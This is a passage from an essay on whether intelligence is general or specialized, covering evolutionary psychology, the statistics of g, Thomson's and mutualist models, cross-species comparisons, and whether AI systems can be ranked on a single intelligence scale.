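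This pattern may mean that a module for understanding other minds is impaired in autism and intact in Williams syndrome. Samuels replies that a body of knowledge could also be impaired in one and intact in the other. One might expect someone with impaired general reasoning to have trouble using that knowledge, and people with Williams syndrome do fail some harder questions about other people's minds. Samuels concludes that the evidence does not favour either model.

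His Library Model leaves open how the general mechanism finds relevant knowledge, just as a reader in a large library needs some way of finding the right book. Inherited knowledge about snakes is useful only if the mechanism retrieves it when there is a snake in the grass. The model therefore makes combinatorial explosion less serious but doesn't explain how people solve the frame problem.

### Mechanisms for new problems

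If selection builds mechanisms only for problems that recur, it is hard to explain why people are so good at solving new ones. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that our ancestors' surroundings changed too often for specialized solutions to be enough. Pollen records from Europe show repeated shifts between moist forest and cold, dry steppe during the past million years, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. On this view, the particular problems differed, but the need to deal with unfamiliar ones recurred, so selection could favour mechanisms for doing that.

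Chiappe and MacDonald agree with Cosmides and Tooby that people could not have evolved as purely general problem solvers. They suggest that inherited motives supply the standard of success that a general mechanism lacks. A hungry child can try different methods, such as crying, copying an older child or working out how to reach a shelf, and can tell from feeling full that one has worked. This is a good answer to the argument from conflicting standards, since a person can use the same reasoning to satisfy many motives. It answers the problem of combinatorial explosion less completely, because there are still countless ways to look for food.

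They find similar abilities in other animals. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some ravens got it by pulling up a length with the beak, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. Each movement may have been innate, but the sequence was new. In another experiment, pigeons learned separately to push a box and to peck at a toy banana, and then combined the two skills to solve a new problem. Pigeons that had learned only one of the skills could not solve it.

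Chiappe and MacDonald attribute this flexibility in people largely to working memory, the ability to keep a goal and the relevant facts in mind while ignoring distractions. They connect it with *g*. People with frontal lobe damage have difficulty planning and sometimes disregard part of a task they have understood. Working memory is useful for cooking, hunting and arithmetic, so it is a plausible candidate for a general-purpose mechanism. But it could hardly do any of these jobs without knowledge and skills from elsewhere in the mind.

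### Improvisational intelligence

Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can solve new problems. In the later chapter, they distinguish dedicated intelligence, the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, the ability to solve new ones. A bison has dedicated intelligence for finding good grass. Improvisational intelligence lets !Kung San hunters in southern Africa tip their arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle. No one could have inherited a mechanism for using that beetle, since most of our ancestors never saw it. Cosmides and Tooby say that people have both kinds of intelligence, and that no other species has nearly as much improvisational intelligence.

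They find this ability puzzling because, on their theory, an evolved mechanism can treat a situation only as an example of a type that recurred in the past. Their tentative explanation starts with the idea that a mind with more specialists can handle more kinds of problem, even though each specialist is narrow. The psychologist William James had suggested in the nineteenth century that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

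A mind with many specialized mechanisms can also interpret the same thing in several ways. A man is a physical object, an animal, somebody's son and a person with beliefs, and each description allows different inferences. A situation can therefore be a new combination of familiar elements. Cosmides and Tooby predict that people will get stuck when the elements themselves are new, and they think this is what happens. Heinrich's ravens fit this account as well as they fit Chiappe and MacDonald's, since the birds combined familiar movements in a new order.

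Combining information is risky when some of it is true only in certain places or at certain times. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true here, while the mushrooms three miles away are deadly. Cosmides and Tooby propose that people have a "scope syntax", a set of mechanisms that label information with the conditions under which it applies. For example, if Bo believes his arrows are at the camp but you know that someone has moved them, you can use his belief to predict where he will go without looking for the arrows there yourself. A parent can imagine a baby reaching a knife on the edge of the counter, and move the knife, without believing that the baby has been hurt. These labels let one specialized mechanism use another's conclusions without spreading errors through the whole mind.

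Cosmides and Tooby admit that no one has a full account of improvisational intelligence, and scope syntax describes what such a mind must be able to do more than it explains how. Chiappe and MacDonald also object that the ability to think about what is true, and for whom, works on any subject, so they would call it domain-general. Cosmides and Tooby could answer that it is specialized because its only job is to track where information applies.

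### How big is a domain?

Evolutionary theory does not settle who is right about scope syntax, because one can describe the same job broadly or narrowly. Atkinson and Wheeler (2004), in *The Grain of Domains*, call this the grain problem. Choosing a mate might be one adaptive problem, several (such as judging health, judging character and recognizing relatives), or part of the larger problem of dealing with other people. A mechanism for understanding people would be general compared with one for detecting cheats, but specialized compared with one that could also plan a route.

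Atkinson and Wheeler conclude that the logic of Darwinism does not require the mind to consist only, or even mostly, of domain-specific parts, and that the mind could combine domain-specific and general ones. Counting modules will not show how general the mind is unless people first agree on the size of a domain, and there may often be no principled way to decide that size.

A mind made of specialized parts can still be versatile, as the hand is, however many modules it has. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of a toaster, which people can use as a paperweight though it was not designed for that. They ask what the mind evolved to do, but they say its mechanisms can also solve problems our ancestors did not face.

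Their arguments also apply differently to machines. Natural selection could favour only abilities that helped our ancestors reproduce, but an engineer can train a machine on any problem for which there are examples or a way to mark the answers. A broad machine would still need a way to ignore most possibilities, but it could get this from specialized parts, from a store of knowledge that one general mechanism uses, or from both.

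## What does the correlation between people's mental test scores show?

Evolutionary psychologists mostly study what all human minds have in common, while psychologists who work with mental tests study how people differ. The best-established finding from mental testing is that scores on different kinds of test all correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *g* summarizes it. It seems to favour general intelligence, but after more than a century of research, they still disagree about what causes it.

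### Spearman's schoolboys

Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904) compared boys at a preparatory school on six measures. These were four exam results, a test of telling apart two notes of nearly the same pitch, and a ranking for musical ability. Spearman calculated the correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

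| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, even the one between Latin and Greek and hearing small differences in pitch.

Spearman realized that errors in the marks would make the measured correlation between subjects lower than the true one. Two sets of French marks for the same boys correlated at only 0.84, and two sets of maths marks at 0.88. To correct for these errors, he divided the correlation between French and maths, 0.67, by the square root of the product of those two figures. This gives 0.67 / √(0.84 × 0.88), or about 0.78.

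If a single factor causes all the correlations, the corrected correlation between any two subjects should equal the product of their correlations with that factor. Spearman estimated these at 0.92 for French and 0.86 for maths. Their product is 0.79, which almost exactly matches the corrected correlation between the two subjects. English and maths fit less well, with a corrected correlation of 0.72 where the prediction is 0.77.

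He concluded that different mental activities correlate because they all depend on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and left its nature to later research. His evidence was thin. He tested 33 boys at this school, based the main pitch results on only the 22 who took music lessons, and had to guess how much error the pitch test contained. But the pattern has held up, and in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) describes it as robust across sets of tests, populations and cultures.

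### How psychologists extract *g*

Psychologists can calculate *g* by finding the first principal component of a set of test scores. They put all the tests on the same scale and find the weights that make people's weighted totals differ as much as possible. A person's weighted total is their *g* score. When the tests all correlate positively, all the weights are positive.

Suppose there are ten tests and every pair correlates at 0.5. Because no test stands out, the first component weights all ten equally, and it accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55 percent, of the variance. In real test batteries the share is typically 40 to 60 percent, according to Krakauer.

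The rest of the variance has a structure too. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a three-level hierarchy of abilities, based on his survey of several hundred sets of test data. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as spelling or remembering lists of digits. The middle level groups narrow abilities that correlate especially strongly into broad ones, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (using what one has learned). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and *g*, at the top, summarizes those correlations.

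Because *g* leaves half the variance unexplained, it ranks people only roughly. If two people chosen at random take the ten tests in the example, and scores follow a bell curve, one will beat the other on all ten about 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent if the tests were unrelated. In the other 82 percent of pairs, the person with the lower *g* does better on at least one test, and someone who cared mainly about that test could prefer that person.

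### What *g* predicts

Scores on mental tests are fairly stable. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that about half the variance is stable from age 11 to about age 80, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Tests in infancy predict later scores much less well. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, cites a 1949 study that found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18.

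Krakauer lists education, health and job performance among the things that *g* predicts. For a long time, the usual estimate for job performance was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a mistaken correction made this estimate much too high.

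The correction deals with a real problem. If a firm hires only applicants with high test scores, researchers can measure job performance only among people with similar scores. The test will then seem to predict less than it would among all the applicants, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. They can work out by how much from studies that tested applicants before the firm chose among them. But about 80 percent of the studies tested people who already had the job, and firms had almost never used that test to hire them. Their scores usually varied almost as much as the applicants' scores, so the full adjustment made the correlation too big.

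Sackett and colleagues reduced the estimated correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31, and their 2023 article lists a newer figure of 0.23. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which uses data from this century, reports 0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.51 accounts for 26 percent of the differences in job performance, while 0.22 accounts for about 5 percent. Critics object that leaving out a correction when the data for it are missing is also a judgement, and may make the new figures too low.

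Measures designed for a particular job now predict job performance better than general ability tests do. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation with performance is 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. This slightly favours specialization. However, employers can't test job knowledge in beginners who will learn the work after being hired, though they can still give them a general test.

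None of these figures shows that *g* is a cause. A pupil's average mark this year predicts next year's marks quite well but does not cause them.

### Thomson's random halves

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that Spearman's correlations did not require a general factor. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice to generate artificial test scores. Some throws counted towards several tests, but none towards all of them. The scores still showed the orderly pattern of correlations that Spearman had taken as evidence of one common factor. Thomson concluded that Spearman's cases were equally consistent with a general ability and with none.

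He later developed this into a model in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, which he called bonds. Suppose the mind has 1,000 elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in the others. Each test uses a random 500, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 elements, which is half of what goes into each score, so the tests will correlate at about 0.5.

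Ten tests of this kind have the same correlations as the ten in the earlier example, so their first component also accounts for 55 percent of the variance. Yet no general ability produces that component. Only about one element in a thousand is used in all ten tests, and those elements have no more effect on a score than any others.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the idea in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes Thomson's and Spearman's models as statistically indistinguishable, although they give very different accounts of how the brain works. Correlations between test scores therefore cannot show which model is right, however many are collected.

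Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, considers Thomson's model a restatement of Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and points out that Thomson did not claim it described how the mind physically works. Tredoux has a point, since the model does contain a general quantity, the sum of a person's strengths in all 1,000 elements. A long enough series of tests would measure this sum very accurately. But a person could raise the sum only by strengthening individual elements.

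Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, based on facts that the model has trouble explaining. First, some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although one would expect a narrow test to use few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to widely shared elements should impair many.

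These objections are good against a version in which elements are drawn at random from the whole mind, but weaker against one in which some elements serve only language, others only spatial tasks, and a few nearly everything.

### Overlapping processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a theory of roughly this kind in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016). They hold that answering a test item uses some processes specific to its subject, such as vocabulary, and some executive processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in working memory. Very different tests draw on the same executive processes, so their scores correlate.

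In Thomson's model, strength in one element can make up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway think that an executive process can instead be a bottleneck. Suppose someone's working memory can handle only half the items on a difficult verbal test and half the items on a difficult spatial test. This weakness limits both scores to half, even if the person has a perfect vocabulary and excellent spatial skills.

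On this theory, *g* is a summary of several processes, none of which is intelligence itself. But the theory includes mechanisms that work on many kinds of problem, much as Chiappe and MacDonald suggested when they connected *g* with working memory. Someone can therefore deny that *g* is a single thing and still believe in domain-general mechanisms.

### Abilities that help one another

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation of the correlation that needs no shared elements or processes. They called it mutualism, a term from biology, and compared the mind to a lake. If biologists found that lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and more kinds of plant, they could look for a single "lake quality" behind all three, but they would also consider that, among other links, clean water helps the plants and the plants shelter the fish. As a child grows up, mental abilities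 may support one another in the same way. For example, a better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient.

The model adapts an equation that ecologists use for animal populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. Its growth rate is aᵢ, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, which depends on things like the brain tissue available for it. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when an ability reaches its own limit plus the help it gets from the others:

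xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every person's limits varied independently around 3, so a high limit for one ability made a high limit for another no more likely. Every *M* was 0.05. With these numbers, an average person's abilities each end up at 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. If one of that person's limits rises from 3 to 4, the ability concerned rises from 12 to about 13.1, and each of the other fifteen rises to about 12.2.

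These small benefits are enough to produce a positive manifold. The simulated abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When the researchers set every *M* to zero, the correlations disappeared. When they kept every *M* at zero but gave each person limits that tended to be high or low together, as a single-cause theory would suggest, the results looked almost the same as with mutualism.

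If *g* is a single cause, two people with the same *g* have the same amount of some underlying property. Under mutualism, one person may score high because of an excellent memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because they have no serious weakness. One way to decide between the theories is therefore to look for the underlying property. Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons, among others. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that such factors play a major role, but say that none is generally accepted as the cause of *g*.

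Mutualism can also be tested by looking at how children develop. In its simple version, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they help one another, so *g* should account for more of the variance in test scores as children get older. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The general factor became only slightly stronger up to about age 10, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. The paper concludes that the results did not confirm mutualism, but acknowledges important limitations.

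A more direct test follows the same people over time, as Rogier Kievit and colleagues did in 2017 with 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at abstract reasoning, and those who began as better reasoners improved more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, but an unmeasured factor, such as better schooling, could also have improved both.

### The case for a common cause

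Defenders of a single cause often cite Wendy Johnson and colleagues, who in 2004 gave more than 400 adults three batteries of tests by different designers. They extracted *g* from each battery separately and found the three versions almost identical. Krakauer reports correlations above 0.95. If *g* were an artifact of the tests chosen, it should have differed from battery to battery.

This is a reasonable answer to criticisms such as Economics from the Top Down's *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist*, which argues that any overall score depends on an arbitrary choice of tasks. The choice evidently matters little among the kinds of tests psychologists use. But the study doesn't show what would happen if the tests also covered sport, painting and handling people, which the critic complains IQ tests leave out.

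Thomson's model also predicts this result. If two batteries have 20 tests each, and each test draws on a random half of the same pool, every test correlates at 0.5 with every other. The total scores on the two batteries then correlate at 0.95, although there is no general ability. If the analysis also removes the part of each score that is peculiar to one test, as Johnson and colleagues' did, the correlation rises to 1. Their finding is good evidence that different batteries measure the same thing, but that thing could still be a sum.

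Biology provides more direct support, because some single causes clearly affect many abilities at once. Severe iodine deficiency early in life, for instance, impairs mental development broadly. Kaufman (2011), in *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, describes a proposal that ordinary differences in *g* arise similarly, from harmful mutations or developmental problems that each affect many mental mechanisms. He prefers to explain *g* by mechanisms that most complex tasks share, but thinks both explanations are probably true. He thinks *g* is highly unlikely to come from a single process.

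Genetic studies also find overlap between abilities. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues analysed DNA and scores on seven mental tests from several hundred thousand British adults. A general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 percent of the genetic variance in the tests. That suggests that many of the same genes affect different abilities, but it doesn't show how. A gene might affect every brain cell, or it might directly affect only memory, which then helps the other abilities to grow. In the second case the gene would still be associated with all the test scores.

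### Does training one ability improve the others?

If abilities help one another or share elements, improving one might improve the rest. Psychologists call it near transfer when training helps with similar tasks and far transfer when it helps with very different ones.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, meaning that it combines earlier meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of many studies. Training working memory improved performance on other memory tasks, but its effects on less similar abilities, such as reasoning and language, were small or absent. These are called far-transfer effects, and they were also small or absent for learning chess or music and for playing video games. Once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results,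 the average far-transfer effect was zero.

School seems to do better. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Cleverer pupils may stay at school longer, so the studies had to separate the effect of schooling from that of prior ability. Some adjusted for earlier test scores. Others looked at changes in the law that kept pupils at school for longer, or compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. Each extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, on a scale where about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

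The two findings are compatible, because a year at school is much longer than a typical training programme and covers many subjects. Pupils could gain IQ points by learning many separate skills, without any of them transferring far. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had found some evidence for this in a study of about 1,100 Scots who took tests at age 11 and again at about 70. Those with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the pattern fitted improvements in particular skills better than an improvement in *g*.

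The lack of far transfer is awkward for mutualism but doesn't refute it. In the model, an ability's final level depends on the limits and on how much the abilities help one another, so a temporary boost doesn't change it. A few weeks of memory exercises might therefore have no lasting effect. To explain the gains from schooling, a mutualist could say that years of education change the limits or the connections, but this claim would need independent evidence.

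The training studies also don't show that people lack a general-purpose mechanism for learning. A computer doesn't get better at accounting by running a chess program, though it uses the same processor for both. Likewise, people may use one mechanism to learn both chess and algebra without improving that mechanism.

### Horsepower

Steven Pinker attributes *g* to many things that contribute to the brain's efficiency, including the thickness of the cortex and the speed of signals between neurons. He compares *g* to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't describe a mechanism. The comparison holds up in one respect, since none of the theories above treats a *g* score as an explanation of how people think.

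But horsepower is closer to Spearman's view than to Thomson's. An engineer can measure one car's horsepower without comparing it with other cars, and a more powerful engine will make the same car accelerate faster and climb better. If Thomson or the mutualists are right, *g* is not this kind of quantity. Pinker's other comparison, with a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car, suits their theories better, because a rating sums up several good features without causing any of them. Researchers have not settled which theory is right, so they don't know which comparison fits *g*.

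Either way, differences between people reveal little about what all people share. In a fleet of taxis that differ only in tyre wear, those with good tyres will brake, corner and pull away better than the rest, so scores on the three tests will correlate. A statistician would extract a strong general factor from these scores, and it would reflect tyre wear. The engine moves every car, but it would not show up in the correlations because all the engines are identical.

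So the positive manifold does not show that the mind has one general-purpose mechanism. It could arise in a mind made entirely of specialized modules, if something like nutrition or nerve speed affected all of them. And if everyone had an identical general-purpose mechanism, that mechanism would produce no *g*. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, trace this gap between the study of general mechanisms and that of individual differences to a 1957 paper by the psychologist Lee Cronbach, and say that it persists.

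Kaufman and three colleagues studied general intelligence and specialized reasoning mechanisms together, using Wason's card puzzle. They gave people 70 problems, some with arbitrary rules, some about avoiding danger and some about catching cheats. As Cosmides and Tooby would predict, far more people solved the problems about danger and cheating than the arbitrary ones. But people with higher *g* were more accurate on all three kinds, including the two for which people are supposed to have special mechanisms. So even if a module makes cheats easier to catch, people still differ in how well they catch them.

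## Can all minds be ranked on one scale?

A *g* score ranks people against other people on tests designed for people, so it can't rank an octopus or a chess program. Legg and Hutter meant their formula to apply to all of them, but its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine. Even so, many forecasts about AI assume that people, animals and machines can all be ranked on one scale.

### The ladder of minds

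The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a single scale of intelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes it as a line with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end. Kelly argues that if intelligence is a quantity like loudness in decibels, it is easy to imagine turning it up past the human level until it becomes "a roar". Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which Bostrom describes an AI system that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, later matches the combined intellect of all humanity, and finally becomes a "strong superintelligence".

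Kelly thinks this picture is left over from an old mistake about evolution. Before Darwin, people imagined a ladder of being with animals on the rungs below them, and many still imagine evolution as a climb from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans. Kelly prefers a diagram by the biologist David Hillis, in which life branches outwards from the centre of a disk and every species alive today lies on the rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and people all have three billion years of successful reproduction behind them, so Kelly counts them as equally evolved. He concludes that neither evolution nor intelligence forms a ladder.

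He is right about evolution, but his conclusion about intelligence doesn't follow. Cheetahs and snails are equally evolved in his sense, but cheetahs are faster.

Kelly also has a separate argument about minds. He asks the reader to put eight animals in order of intelligence, among them a parrot, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence that such an order exists. Animals clearly differ in how they think, but each species has its own mixture of strengths. A squirrel, he says, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. (Squirrels also find buried nuts by smell, so this may exaggerate their memory.)

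An essay in The New Atlantis supports Kelly with another example. Dogs respond to people's voices, faces and gestures in ways that chimpanzees can't, but they can't use tools as crows do. The essay concludes that it is not really meaningful to ask which of the three is most intelligent.

These examples show that no species is best at everything, but species that are good at one task might still tend to be good at others. If so, one number could describe each species' abilities fairly well. A postscript to the New Atlantis essay concedes that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others. By the time Kelly wrote in 2017, psychologists had been looking for a similar pattern among animals for decades.

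### Do animal species fall into an order?

*Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined experiments on 24 primate genera, or groups of closely related species, such as the macaques. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, including working food off a bent wire, sorting objects into jars, and remembering where someone had hidden food. In one experiment, the animals watched an experimenter put food into one container in each of eight pairs. Chimpanzees then chose the correct container 87 percent of the time, and macaques 61 percent.

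The researchers gave each genus a single overall score. The scores correctly predicted which of two genera had done better in 194 of 229 comparisons, or 85 percent. Allowing each genus to have special strengths at particular kinds of problem did not improve the predictions. The great apes (chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans) scored better than any other group of primates.

The 85 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested the scores on the same results they had used to calculate them. Some of the results also came from very few animals. One memory experiment included a single orang-utan, a single chimpanzee and a single gorilla. Still, the study provides the kind of evidence that Kelly said did not exist, at least for primates. Deaner and colleagues chose primates because most rely on sight and have skilful hands, which makes it reasonable to give them the same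 tests. It would be much harder to design a test that was fair to both a gorilla and a blue whale.

Deaner and colleagues also reject the idea of ranking animals on one scale of intelligence, which they call "flawed". They claim only that some primates have an ability that helps them in many different situations.

Their data came entirely from non-social problems, and social ones produce a different order. The Primate Cognition Test Battery, which researchers have given to several primate species, covers physical problems, such as tracking a hidden object, and social ones, such as working out what someone is trying to do. *The lemur baseline* reports that apes and baboons beat lemurs on problems about space, but that lemurs did as well as monkeys and apes on the social tests overall, even though a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. On the tests of understanding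 other minds, every other species except the mouse lemur beat the great apes. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found that baboons and macaques did about as well as great apes on most of the tests.

Human toddlers who also took the battery did about as well as great apes on the physical problems and better on the social ones, so they rank at least as high as the apes however one weights the two kinds of problem. The order of apes and lemurs, however, can depend on how much weight the social tests get.

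*A Modular Mind* measured how much a species' overall level matters compared with its special strengths. In tests of seven primate species, overall level and special strengths each accounted for 17 percent of the variation in performance, and neither accounted for the other 66 percent. Spider monkeys, for instance, did much better than the other six species on problems that involved using one object to get at another, but not on every kind of problem. Deaner and colleagues had included only procedures that revealed clear differences between genera, which may be partly why a single score seemed to work so well for them.

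Comparisons that go beyond primates are rarer. MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on two problems. In one, an animal learned to find food in one place, watched someone move it, and had to resist searching the old place. In the other, it learned to take food from the side of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent one without bumping into the front. Species with larger brains tended to do better. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that lived in larger groups did not.

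Later work has weakened this apparent ranking by brain size. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalysed the results and found that only monkeys and apes had done better than chance on the problem with the moved food, and that the connection with brain size held only among them. Ravens, crows and jackdaws have since matched the great apes on the transparent tube, despite their much smaller brains. *The comparative science of "self-control"* questions whether the two problems reveal much about how self-control evolved, let alone intelligence as a whole.

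Field observations cover many more species. Biologists have counted reports of wild animals inventing new behaviour, using tools, deceiving one another and learning from one another. These counts correlate positively across hundreds of species of birds and primates, according to *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010). People report more of every kind of behaviour in species they watch more closely, so the counts are useful only if researchers correct for this, as they usually do.

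The evidence is therefore mixed, but Kelly overstated his case. Species differ in overall ability as well as in special skills. Primates can be roughly ranked on physical problems, though nobody has produced a ranking of Kelly's eight animals.

### Differences within a species

A ranking of species doesn't show that individuals within a species differ in general ability. Chimpanzees could all be equally clever and still be cleverer than every macaque. To find a general factor like *g*, researchers have to test many animals of the same species on several tasks.

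Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, say that most studies that looked for a general factor within or among primate groups have found one. They also cite reports of general factors in rodents, rabbits, raccoons, ravens, pigeons, cats and dogs. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* found a general factor among cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, but it accounted for only a small part of the differences on each task. *A Modular Mind* found no sign that some individuals were better overall than others of their species.

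In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only about 0.19. If ten tests all correlated at that level, their first principal component would account for about 27 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 60 percent in people.

Part of the gap may come from measurement errors like those Spearman corrected for, since an animal may do badly because it is tired or not hungry. But on present evidence, a single number describes an individual animal less well than it describes a person.

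### Familiar and strange intelligence

Machines share neither our ancestry nor our kind of brain, so their abilities may go together even less predictably. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in a forthcoming paper, "The Global Brain Argument", that AI need not progress from narrow systems to humanlike ones and then to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that she describes chatbots as "savant systems", far better than people at some things and worse at others, such as counting. A chatbot would have to lose some of its abilities to become indistinguishable from an ordinary person. A superintelligence might therefore surprise anyone who expects a humanlike machine to arrive first as a warning.

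Even if intelligence were a single scale, a machine that rose from below the human level to above it could have a different mixture of strengths from humans when it passed through that level, just as two hikers can reach the same height by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that general intelligence has a well-defined level.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. The resemblance can be in what it does or in how it does it. A chatbot that talks like a person but produces its sentences by a nonhuman process is familiar in what it does and strange in how it does it. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, but octopuses, like us, have to find food and mates. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is the strangest intelligence we have met.

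Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image-recognition programs as an example. By making changes too small for a person to notice, researchers can get a program to mislabel a picture that it had labelled correctly. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, which counts against critics' claim that such mistakes prove the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that we can't infer much about a machine's other abilities from one bizarre failure or from a high score on an IQ test.

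Their main argument against a single scale is that its results would depend on how it was built. Building one would mean dividing all thinking into types of task, deciding how much each type counts, measuring performance on each, and combining the results. One formula might rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different number. The division into tasks also affects the result. If all tasks count equally, splitting chess into openings, middle games and endgames triples its weight.

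Using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, which presumably also have general intelligence, shouldn't be the standard instead. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic. They can also pursue their goals in only a few environments, and can't do so in the deep sea or inside a star.

The argument is convincing as an objection to an exact number, but an index can be useful even if no set of weights is uniquely correct. Statisticians who measure inflation weight goods such as bread and rent according to what people buy. Dhar and colleagues' stated list of tasks provides a similar basis for weights when measuring AI systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also rely on Gardner's view that people's abilities correlate poorly, but scores on different mental tests consistently show positive correlations, and the stronger these are, the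 less the choice of weights affects the ranking.

### When the weights matter and when they don't

Suppose three systems take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Average if test 1 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 55 | 61.7 | 58.8 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 60 | 80.0 | 83.8 |

B beats A when the tests are weighted equally, but A beats B if test 1 counts double. In general, A beats B whenever the weight of test 1 is greater than the weight of test 2 plus an eighth of the weight of test 3.

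C scores highest on every test, so it ranks above both A and B under any positive weights, even though the order of A and B is unsettled.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* uses this point against Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Playing center field in baseball requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but the essay's author says every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than he is, because they are far better at each of those skills. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way, however many dimensions intelligence has. The author expects machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another.

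A reader of the essay objected that we know which skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. Without a list, it is hard to prove that a machine is better than people at everything. The claim is still meaningful, because we can test it on any set of tasks, and a single task that people do better would refute it.

Dominance still doesn't provide a scale. C is better than both A and B, but how much better depends on how the tests are weighted. With equal weights, C leads A by 20 points and B by about 18. If test 1 counts double, C leads A by about 16 and B by 25. So even if every new machine dominated the one before, people could disagree about whether intelligence was growing exponentially.

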